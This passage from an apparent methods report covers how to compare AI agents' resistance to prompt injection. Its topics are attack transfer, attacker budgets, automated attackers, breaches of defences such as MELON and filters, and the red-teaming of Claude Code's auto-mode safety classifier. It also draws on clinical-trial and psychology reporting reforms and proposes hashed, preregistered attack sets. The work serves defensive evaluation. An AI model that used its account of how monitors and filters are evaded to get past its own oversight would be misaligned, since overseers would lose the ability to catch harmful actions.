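Attackers often find an attack on one model and use it on another. This is called transfer, and it can distort a comparison in either direction.

After the Arena closed, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models. Attacks that had breached Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that an attack that overcomes strong training exploits a weakness most models share, while simpler attacks work on weak models.

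The result of a replay therefore depends on where the attacks came from. Only 2.5% of the whole set breached Opus 4.5, but fewer than 2% of the attacks in that set were found on Opus 4.5. In the contest, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro at by far the highest rate, yet in the replay they succeeded less often against it (45%) than against Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

A model also does badly on attacks that were selected because they had beaten it. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences, which worked again on the original model in 67% of trials and on the other two models in 12%. The direction of transfer mattered here too. Sequences found on GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those found on Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. If a tester breaches agent A, replays the same attacks on agent B and reports that B is more secure, the difference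 may reflect only the order in which the agents were tested.

The August 2026 comparison used attacks aimed at Claude Opus 4.7, a relative of the Claude models in the results. If related models share weaknesses, this made Claude Code look less secure. The Arena results provide a little evidence that they do, since attacks found on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7, which would have made Claude Code look more secure. Anthropic did not have these 72 scenarios, but it could have had similar ones. The published results cannot show which effect was larger.

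A fairer design gives each configuration its own attacker with the same budget. For example, one attacker would make 100 attempts per scenario on Claude Code, and another of equal skill would make 100 on Codex. Testers could then replay each attacker's successful attacks on the other product to see how far the two share weaknesses. Automated attackers make equal skill easier to arrange, because the same program can attack both products. But one program may happen to suit one target, so using several is safer. With three attacking models, Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as with the best single model, at three times the cost.

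### Stating the budget

Attackers given the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of computing. Damianakis and Psounis compared automated attackers on Qwen3.6-35B under the same limit on total computing, including any training before the test.

| Attacker | Training beforehand | Attempts per scenario | Breached at first attempt | Breached within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | about 78 GPU-hours | 41 | 42.6% | 84.1% |
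| PIMiner | about 2 GPU-hours | 32 | 31.9% | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, refining a stock attack | none | 601 | 10.4% | 68.2% |

PIMiner looks three times as strong as AutoPI after one attempt, but clearly weaker once both have used their computing budgets. PIMiner uses more than 20 times as much computation per attempt, because it writes about ten thousand tokens (fragments of words) each time.

Two defended products can swap places in the same way, as an earlier example showed, so a report should show the whole curve. For each scenario, the tester records the number of attempts, T, before the first success. The curve is then

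F(k) = share of scenarios with T ≤ k

and the report plots it for both configurations on the same axes. If one curve is lower throughout, that configuration resisted better at every level of effort tested. If the curves cross, the answer depends on how persistent the attacker is. The horizontal axis could also show dollars, computing time or hours of human work.

If a scenario is still unbroken at the limit, the tester knows only that T exceeds the limit, just as doctors running a trial know only that some patients outlived it. Statisticians can handle this if every attacker stops at the same limit. It is harder in a contest like the Arena, because people who give up early have probably found their target hard, so their missing results would have differed from everyone else's.

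Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. That is reasonable for testing whether a defence is robust, but less useful for comparing products, because two products that are eventually breached would both score 100%, even if one took an afternoon and the other took six months.

An attacker's budget also includes knowledge of the defence. Against MELON, which runs the agent a second time to detect injected instructions, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. Their attacks on filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real product may not reveal. A usable budget statement would cover the number of attempts, the computing used, the attacker's knowledge and feedback,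 and any practice on the target before counting began. For human attackers, it would also cover their number, experience, hours and pay.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

A large number of attacks can rely on very few distinct ideas. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith breached 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer breached 33% and produced 4,282.

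The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. In the worst case for each copy, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and in 11 of 40 against the other. Treating these counts as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.1, so this result alone is weak evidence. The pattern is more convincing because it appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

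Their explanation is that automated attackers tend to reuse a trick once it works. Both programs had checks to encourage variety, but these compared wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Consistent with this explanation, Damianakis and Psounis found one form of persuasion, a claim of authority, in over 99% of the successful attacks by Climbing the Hill. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a similar pattern in 1,433 winning attacks from a contest, where the same moves kept recurring against agents with quite different jobs.

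If one configuration happens to resist the trick that dominates the test, it will look far more secure, even though the test hasn't shown how it handles other attacks. Even an adaptive attacker can leave some attacks poorly tested. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which a general attacker breached in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to a single technique, it breached 64%. The general attacker was free to use that technique but evidently did not use it as effectively as it could have.

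Damianakis and Psounis propose reporting coverage, the share of techniques on a published list that produced at least one success. A version of their own attacker that tries every technique in turn succeeded with 31 of 34. Climbing the Hill succeeded with 21, though it breached about twice as many scenarios. The comparison somewhat favours their attacker, because they wrote the list and their attacker draws its attacks from it. When they measured variety across all scenarios without the list, PIMiner did as well on one measure and better on another.

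The field has no agreed list of attack techniques yet, but testers can group their attacks by technique, publish the grouping rule and report each configuration's results for every group. They can also use these groups as clusters when calculating confidence intervals.

### What fixed sets are good for

Anyone who has a fixed attack set can repeat the test, and the result does not depend on how inventive a particular attacker was. Both configurations face identical attacks, so the tester can use the more powerful paired methods. Fixed-set tests also take few enough resources to run on every new version, which makes them good at catching regressions, where an update brings back a weakness that developers had already fixed. Adaptive tests are poorly suited to catching regressions because a change in the success rate might come from the attacker rather than the update.

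Many attackers do not adapt. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. A fixed set of common attacks is a reasonable way to measure that benefit.

A failure on a fixed set is also solid evidence, since an agent that obeys a well-known attack has a weakness that any attacker can use. A pass is much weaker evidence, and it gets weaker as developers train against published attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so their scores have little room to improve. Anthropic, in a system card that Damianakis and Psounis quote, warns that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security".

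Reports should include both kinds of result under separate names. A "fixed-set success rate" should be reported with the date of the attacks and the models they came from. An "adaptive success rate" should be reported with the attacker's budget and, ideally, the curve of success rate against budget. Attacks that succeed in an adaptive test can be added to the next version of the fixed set.

In these terms, every figure in the August table is a fixed-set success rate, because nobody revised the 72 scenarios in response to Claude Code or Codex. Rehberger's figures are adaptive but cover only one product, so neither test provides an adaptive comparison of Claude Code and Codex.

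### Guarantees from design

The design of some agents protects them against planted instructions, however the model responds to the text. He and colleagues give the example of CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, so that the material cannot redirect the plan. A simpler example is a sandbox with no network connection. Even an attacker who fully controls the agent inside it cannot send the user's files out over the network, unless the sandbox itself has a flaw.

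A guarantee of this kind covers every attacker who stays within its assumptions, including those who adapt. Nasr and colleagues note that cryptographers similarly define security against all attackers with limited computing power. A measured rate covers only the attacks tried. Damianakis and Psounis tested defences by rewording injections, so they left out CaMeL, whose defence does not depend on the wording.

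Testers can still attack the guarantee's assumptions, since the software may have bugs or its rules may permit too much. The guarantee also doesn't cover some harms. An agent that plans to pay a bill might follow its plan exactly and pay an amount the attacker wrote on the bill, and the agent in the sandbox could still delete the files.

Some system-level defences also come without a guarantee. Damianakis and Psounis replayed successful attacks against three defences, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which control an agent's actions or isolate untrusted text. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks worked again. These rates are lower limits because the attacker did not adapt to the defences. The defences also reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

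A report should state a guarantee in words, including the harm it rules out and the assumptions it depends on, and not list it in the column of attack success rates. There it would appear as 0%, the same as auto mode's result, which means only that none of the 720 attacks succeeded.

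## What reporting rules changed in clinical trials and psychology

Medical researchers have had a shared checklist for reporting trials since 1996, and psychologists began to tighten their reporting rules after 2011, as doubts grew about many published findings. Like a vendor comparing its agent with a rival's, researchers in both fields hope for a particular result, make many small decisions during the study, and choose what to publish after seeing the data. Their experience is probably the best available evidence on whether reporting rules can limit the bias this creates.

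### What a trial report must contain

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. The standard checklist for reporting such a trial is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items.

One item covers the primary outcome, the main result by which the researchers will judge the treatment. Authors must state what they measured (such as systolic blood pressure), how they expressed it (such as the change since the start of the trial), how they combined the patients' results, and when they took the measurement. "Blood pressure" alone leaves most of this open. Two kinds of reading, three ways of expressing them, two ways of combining patients' results and four dates make 48 possible outcomes. A researcher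 who can choose among them after the trial has a good chance of finding one that favours the treatment.

Trial reports also include a flow diagram showing how many patients in each group started, received the treatment, dropped out and entered the analysis. Suppose 100 patients take a new drug and 100 take the old one. The new drug makes 20 people so ill that they leave the trial, and 40 of the remaining 80 recover. On the old drug, 45 of the 100 recover. The new drug's recovery rate is 50% among the patients who stayed, which is higher than the old drug's 45%, but only 40% among everyone who started. Agent tests can lose runs similarly, and a flow diagram would have clearly shown the formatting failures in Bounite and Iklassov's delimiter test.

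Naming an outcome helps only if researchers do it before they see the results. Other people can check this in a trial registry, a public database with dated entries. A 1997 US law created one such registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers enter a trial's design and its primary and secondary outcomes. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports that many major journals made prospective registration a condition of publication shortly after 2001. Under CONSORT, researchers may still change an outcome during the trial if they report the change and explain why.

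Journals that endorse CONSORT publish more complete reports. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 checklist items. They add that this cannot prove that endorsement caused the difference. Careful authors may prefer journals that endorse CONSORT, and those journals may already have had stricter editors.

### Heart trials before and after registration

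Kaplan and Irvin studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Researchers nearly always publish trials this large, so unpublished failures should not distort the comparison much.

| | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 on |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
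| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Article names a primary outcome | 23 | 25 |
| Article includes a flow diagram | 5 | 14 |

The fall in the share of trials that found a benefit is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). Kaplan and Irvin suggest that researchers on the earlier trials could measure many things and present the most successful one as the main result. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, which gives this explanation some support. If researchers had been free to present one of those measures as the main result, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate.

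Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their comparison is still not an experiment. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered before publication, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that the later trials tested treatments against stronger alternatives, since about 60% of trials in each period used a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials.

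Their tables also show that 12 of the 25 later trials began before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so the trial researchers could not have registered an outcome there before starting. They may still have settled on the outcome before seeing any results, but registration before publication does not prove that they did.

Deaths from any cause provide a partial check, because researchers cannot redefine death. Of the 24 earlier trials that reported deaths, 5 found a significant reduction, compared with at most 1 of the 25 later ones. This decline could be due to chance (p = 0.29). If it is real, freedom to choose the primary outcome cannot be the whole explanation.

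The 8% may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* analyzed 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Registration probably explains part of the fall in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, but it's impossible to tell from their data how much.

### Switching outcomes after registration

Registration does not stop researchers from reporting something other than what they registered. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers. For each of the 67 trials, the team compared the outcomes in the article with those in the trial's protocol (its detailed plan) or, if no pre-trial protocol was public, in its registry entry. They accepted any change the authors had declared.

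The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new, about 5.4 per trial. Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy.

The 87% includes minor lapses, such as one missing secondary outcome. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the discrepancies changed any trial's conclusion, but they cite an earlier review in which eight studies had examined whether switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results. It did in half the trials.

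The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven of theirs online.

Some editors did not accept responsibility for enforcing the rules. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", although it was on the list of endorsers. It added that any interested reader could compare an article with the registry and protocol. That comparison took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. The two journals that rejected every letter also argued that they lacked the space to report all planned outcomes, but their articles included dozens of unplanned ones.

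The complaint was about undisclosed changes to plans. Editors at *Annals* objected that early plans can be poor and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". They were right that plans sometimes need to change, but CONSORT already allows for this.

Goldacre and colleagues could detect the switching only because registration gave them dated records to compare the articles with. They later learned of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they had recorded.

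### How flexible analysis produces findings

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) reported in *False-Positive Psychology* that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.040). They ran a real experiment with 20 students and reported it truthfully, to show how easily ordinary research choices can produce a false finding.

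They then simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect. The table shows how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level when a researcher had some freedom to choose.

| What the researcher may choose | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to collect more data if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
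| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The combined false-positive rate is much higher than the rate for any single choice because each choice multiplies the number of possible analyses. Checking the results repeatedly also raises the false-positive rate. A researcher who starts with 10 people in each group and tests again after every addition, up to 50 per group, will find a significant effect 22% of the time even when there is no real effect.

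People who test agents have similar choices. They can report success per run or the share of scenarios breached, add scenarios until a gap appears, exclude runs with errors, or leave out a permission mode. Some of these choices can do more damage than those in the simulations, which only make chance findings more likely. The order of the tools can reverse a ranking, so a tester who tried two orders and published one could choose which configuration ranked higher, and a larger sample would not correct this.

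Simmons and colleagues proposed six rules for authors, most of them about disclosure. Before collecting data, authors would decide when to stop. They would collect at least 20 observations per condition or justify collecting fewer, and list every variable and condition. If they excluded data or adjusted for another variable, they would also report the result without the exclusion or adjustment. Simmons and colleagues considered the burden small but acknowledged that the rules would not stop deliberate fraud.

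### How many findings survived a second test

*Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% reported significant results, compared with only 36% of the replications. The replication effects were on average half as large as the original effects.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results from a much larger project, which tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The work was part of SCORE, a programme involving 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original.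 The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Most of the replications were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time.

The 49% replication rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. They point out that a failed replication does not prove the original claim wrong, and that some shrinkage in effect sizes is normal because they chose only positive results to repeat. Flexible analysis is one likely cause of the failures, along with small samples and journals' preference for significant findings.

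The replication rate did not differ significantly between papers from different years, although the sample covered 2009 to 2018, when psychologists were debating reform. This is weak evidence about whether the reforms work, because the strictest one was still rare in 2018.

### Review before the results exist

One reform is the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's question and methods and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. Authors then have less reason to search for a significant finding, and editors cannot reject a study because its results are not significant.

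Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports they had found in psychology by November 2018 with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The format probably accounts for much of this gap, but researchers chose which format to use and may have used registered reports more often for hypotheses they doubted.

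Preregistration usually involves no such review. Researchers record their own plans, which can be vague. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. One sign is a surplus of results that only just pass the significance threshold.

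Of the 314 articles in the sample, 83 described trials that the researchers had registered before the trial ended. Registration alone made no detectable difference to p-hacking. For 44 of the 83, the researchers had also filed a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses and the planned tests. These articles showed less p-hacking around the 5% threshold. Economists can register a trial with only minimal information, so registration without a plan does very little to limit how they analyze the data.

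Brodeur and colleagues caution that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory, because the researchers who now write them may be more careful than those who don't. They also treat their own study as exploratory because they cannot prove they posted their plan before analysing any data.

The cited evidence on medicine is mixed. In unpublished work, Fang and Humphreys found no change in the pattern of results near the significance threshold after medical journals began to require registration. Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced the bias towards sponsors in drug trials.

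Some advocates of preregistration have failed to follow it themselves. In 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper by Protzko and colleagues, which had claimed that rigorous practices, including preregistration, could make new findings highly replicable. Its authors included the head of the Center for Open Science, which campaigns for preregistration. Jessica Hullman, who served as a reviewer in the investigation, describes it in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). According to the retraction notice she quotes, the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind their main claim, although the paper stated that they had, and they had chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

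Two reviewers asked about missing details of the pilot studies before publication, but the journal published the paper anyway. The journal retracted it only after a critique by two outside researchers and an investigation of more than seven months. The project's files were public, so Hullman could search them for the pilot preregistrations the paper mentioned, and she found only a handful.

### Which rules were hard to evade

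Authors followed the rules most readily when readers could easily check compliance. All 25 of the later heart trials named a primary outcome in the published article. But the named outcome can differ from the registered one, and readers will notice only if they look up the registration. Most authors did not comply when a rule required them to disclose awkward information. In the COMPare sample, they declared only about 14% of the outcomes they had added.

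Registered reports are harder to evade because the journal has already approved the methods and agreed to publish. A detailed plan has a similar but weaker effect because it leaves fewer choices open once the data are in and makes departures easier to spot. Neither helps much if nobody compares the plan with the final paper.

Outside checking is good at finding problems, as both COMPare and the retraction show, but it is less clear whether it changes what researchers do next. Goldacre and colleagues could not make a journal correct anything, and the most prestigious journals risked little by ignoring them. Someone checking agent tests would be in a similar position unless customers or regulators paid attention to the findings.

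### How far the medical analogy goes

Selective reporting works the same way in agent security as in medicine. A vendor might test its agent against a rival's with four sets of attacks, win on one, and publish accurate numbers for only that one. Hiring an outside firm, as Anthropic did for the August 2026 comparison, stops the developer from choosing individual attacks, but a company that pays for a test can often still decide whether to publish the result.

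Fair comparisons are easier in agent tests than in medical trials because a tester can give two agents exactly the same scenario. A patient usually cannot receive two treatments from the same starting point, so medical researchers need large groups and random assignment. Replication can also be more exact in agent tests. Tyner and colleagues note that a researcher repeating a 2009 political study that used President Obama as an example must now decide whether to use Obama again or the current president. A tester who still has access to the same model and software can rerun the same scenarios unchanged.

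The biggest difference from clinical trials is that attackers can read about a defence and adapt, and developers can train their agents on any attacks that a public test plan lists. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, but they cannot prepare for a trial by reading its protocol. A registry would therefore have to lock in the list of attacks in advance without revealing it, which medical registries never had to do.

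Medicine's timetable is also too slow for agents. The Women's Health Study of aspirin received its first funding in 1991 and published its results on heart disease in 2005, but aspirin was still the same drug. Codex had changed before Anthropic published its August comparison. If a journal review took months, the product it assessed would often be out of use by the end. The useful part of a registered report is that researchers settle their methods before they see the results. A team testing agents could do this once and apply the same methods to every new version.

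Agent tests are cheap to rerun, which makes results easier for outsiders to check but also makes selective reporting easier to hide. A vendor can repeat a test over a weekend until chance produces a significant win, whereas a drug company cannot quietly repeat a trial of several thousand patients. Medical registries therefore have little need to ask how many times researchers ran the same trial, but readers cannot interpret an agent comparison without knowing how many times the vendor ran the test.

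## Registering the attacks before the test

A dated public plan makes it harder for a vendor to rerun a test until its own configuration wins, because readers can compare the published result with the plan. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), the plan should cover the hypotheses, the experimental design and the analysis. Preregistration is harder for agent security because the attacks have to stay secret until the test is over, and an adaptive attacker will not have written its attacks when the tester files the plan.

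### What the plan fixes

Suppose a company sells version 4.2 of an email agent. Version 4.3 adds a filter that screens incoming messages for planted instructions, and the company hires an outside tester to find out whether the filter makes the agent more secure.

The tester starts by naming both configurations exactly. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a template that records the precise model identifier, the full text of every prompt and the date of access, because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. The tester then states the threat model, one primary outcome, the judge and the smallest difference that would matter. These choices determine the number of scenarios and runs. The plan also needs rules for excluding runs, because the tester could easily adjust those rules after seeing the results.

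Vaccaro's template also asks for the history of pilot testing. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before registering one has done nothing wrong, but may have picked the one that happened to give the desired result.

Before running the test, the tester deposits the plan with a registry that records the time. After the test, the tester publishes every planned result and every departure from the plan. A plan for this invented company could read as follows.

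| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Configurations | Versions 4.2 and 4.3, with the same model, system prompt, tools and permissions; 4.3 adds the filter |
| Threat model | A stranger who can send the user one email, does not know the filter's rules, and wants the user's files |
| Primary outcome | Share of scenarios in which the agent sends a file to the attacker at least once in five runs |
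| Judge | A program that checks outgoing mail and network traffic; two people who do not know the version review every success and 100 failures |
| Smallest difference that matters | 5 percentage points |
| Scenarios and runs | 320 separately written scenarios, five runs each on each version (3,200 runs) |
| Exclusions | Rerun once if a technical error keeps the email from the agent; after a second error, call the run inconclusive and report results with it counted each way |
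| Analysis | McNemar's exact test at the 5% level, pairing the versions by scenario |
| Benign utility | 200 ordinary tasks with no attack; the 95% interval must rule out a loss of more than 5 points |
| Earlier testing | Three drafts of the filter, tried on 60 other scenarios |
| Permitted claim | "4.3 resists emailed instructions better than 4.2", only if the primary test favours 4.3 and utility stays within its limit |

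With 320 scenarios, the test has about 80% power if attacks breach 7% of scenarios only on version 4.2, 2% only on version 4.3 and 3% on both. If attacks actually breach 12 scenarios only on 4.2 and 7 only on 4.3, the p-value is 0.36, and the company has to report that it found no clear difference. If the filter did well on emails with attachments, the company can report that, but not as the main result.

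### Committing to secret attacks

The tester can keep the 320 attacks secret until the test by putting a cryptographic hash of them in the plan. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string (64 characters for SHA-256, a common hash function). The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one comma produces a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to reconstruct an unknown file from its hash or to make two files with the same hash.

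Before the test, the tester publishes

commitment = hash(random number + attack file)

and keeps the random number and the file private. Afterwards the tester gives both to an auditor, who recomputes the hash. If it matches, the attacks have not changed. Without the random number, the company could hash every well-known attack collection and look for a match. Cryptographers call the two necessary properties hiding and binding. As *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains, the commitment reveals nothing about its contents, and nobody can open it to different contents later.

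The tester can also hash each attack separately and reveal the attacks one at a time. Anthropic (2026) does this with the software flaws that its models find. On 2 November its public ledger held 7,349 hashes, one for each finding. The company reveals the details of a finding when its disclosure window closes. A hash can also commit the tester to an analysis. *The Fly That Stopped* (2026), a study of agents that search for security holes, recorded a hash of its analysis code before each registered experiment. The code ran once on the data, and the author kept the output even when it came out in the wrong form.

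A matching hash proves less than it may seem to. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of files describing unpatched flaws and acknowledged that the files "could be empty". A tester should also use a registry that someone else runs, so that the date has independent support. Dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash.

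A hash also cannot prove that the tester did not try other attack sets and drop them. A tester could commit to 20 sets and open only the most favourable one. Even if the two versions were equally secure, the new version would have about a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant win. A single numbered ledger makes this kind of selection harder if withdrawn entries stay visible, as they do in Anthropic's. But the ledger won't include tests that someone ran before committing to anything.

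One way to rule out earlier tests is to register the attacks for a model that has not been released. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tried this approach on two tasks with known answers. They registered their prompts and analysis on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven combinations of task and prompt had produced a false finding on the previous model, and only one of them did so on Grok. Most of the false findings were small shifts in 100 items, so some would probably have disappeared by chance. The method would suit an outside tester, who would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model. It would not constrain a vendor, which can test its own next version before release.

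A commitment to the attacks also does not stop the vendor from changing the agent. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a similar commitment to the model, which stops a provider from passing an audit with one model and serving customers another. The customer also needs a cryptographic proof that each answer came from the committed model, but commercial agents do not normally supply one.

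The choice of hash algorithm now needs some care because, on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. Until more is known, a tester can publish hashes from two differently designed functions, such as SHA-256 and SHA3-256, so that a cheat would have to defeat both. If the tester posts the hashes in several public places, proof of the date does not depend on one digital signature.

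### Registering an attacker who adapts

An adaptive attacker writes attacks during the test, so the tester has no finished file to hash beforehand but can register the procedure that will produce the attacks. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) similarly suggested that a plan for tuning models can state the search method instead of the final settings. Vaccaro's template also allows later stages to depend on earlier results if the researcher writes the decision rules in advance.

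For the email agent, the plan could specify two automated attackers, each allowed up to 100 attempts per scenario, across 40 scenarios, against both versions. Both would start from the same ten public attacks. They would see the agent's replies but not the filter's scores, and the agent would remember nothing between attempts. An attacker would move to the next scenario after its first success or its hundredth attempt. The tester would then publish, for both versions, the share of scenarios breached after each number of attempts.

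Without the stopping rule, a tester could keep attacking one version until something worked and give up early on the other. For human attackers, the tester would set recruitment, hours and pay in the plan and assign people to versions at random. The tester would also save every attempt and publish a hash of the log each day, so that nobody could secretly delete inconvenient attempts later.

If a public plan names the attacking programs, the developer can train against them. The tester can avoid this by publishing the budget and stopping rule but putting the programs and their settings in the hashed file.

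### Apollo's retest of auto mode

Anthropic worked with Apollo to harden the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks for the hardening and used a separate set, which Anthropic never saw, for the retest. The two-week pilot used three datasets covering broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Neither Anthropic nor Apollo mentions a registered plan in its account of the pilot.

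The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and held-out attacks combined, which may overstate the effect of the hardening. Anthropic had studied the shared attacks and could have blocked them with narrow fixes that would not stop any others. Apollo had also shared those attacks because they succeeded, and a classifier whose verdicts vary slightly between runs will catch some such attacks on a second try even without improvement.

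The held-out attacks are better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. Anthropic does not give the miss rate on these attacks alone. But the classifier now caught about half of its earlier misses and lost about 2% of its earlier catches, so if the rate was h before the hardening, it was afterwards about

0.5h + 0.02(1 − h)

If h was 12%, the new rate is about 7.8%, slightly worse than the pooled 7%. If h was below about 4%, the hardening made the classifier worse on new attacks.

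Random variation in the verdicts would, on average, move as many attacks from missed to caught as from caught to missed. From a starting miss rate of 12%, about 6 in every 100 attacks moved to caught and fewer than 2 moved to missed, which suggests a real improvement. Anthropic did not publish the number of attacks, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval. It also warns that the resulting 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

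Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods but includes no miss rates. Apollo expects to run more campaigns when developers release new versions of their monitors. Those campaigns will need new held-out attacks because the old ones become less secret with use.

### Leaving the attacks with a third party

The tester in these examples works for the vendor. A neutral custodian could instead hold the attacks and test every vendor's agent on them. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that developers cannot see.

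Data providers in AITE submit an unpublished dataset with a task and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. NIST publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary. NIST started the programme with three tests and results from one model, and plans to expand it in four phases.

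According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first three tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, not agent security. The agency protects submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. It also warns against expecting the results to carry over to new data and tasks.

Still, the arrangement would suit agent security well. Security firms could supply scenarios and vendors could supply agents, and no vendor would choose the attacks used on its rivals. The custodian could publish each vendor's number of submissions next to its score.

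The main obstacle to hiding the attacks from the developer is that many commercial agents run on the developer's servers. When such an agent reads an attack, the text goes to the developer. A custodian can prevent this only by running the whole agent on its own machines. Otherwise it has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep or inspect the traffic.

### How held-out attacks wear out

Developers can learn something about a held-out set from their scores even if the attacks never leak. Suppose a developer submits 20 variants of an agent, each with a true attack success rate of 10%, and the custodian tests them on the same 100 attacks. If the variants' results are independent, the best will score about 5% on average. The developer can release that variant and advertise the 5%, but new attacks would succeed against it about 10% of the time. Publishing the number of submissions would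 let readers see the problem, and limiting submissions would reduce it.

The attacks also become outdated as attackers invent new techniques and developers fix weaknesses they have learned about elsewhere. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) suggests regularly releasing new data and rotating the official test sets. A custodian that replaces its attacks should run the old and new sets on one unchanged agent, because otherwise a harder set would make it look as if the product had become less secure. The custodian can add the retired attacks to the public set that developers use to catch regressions.

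### How registered studies have gone

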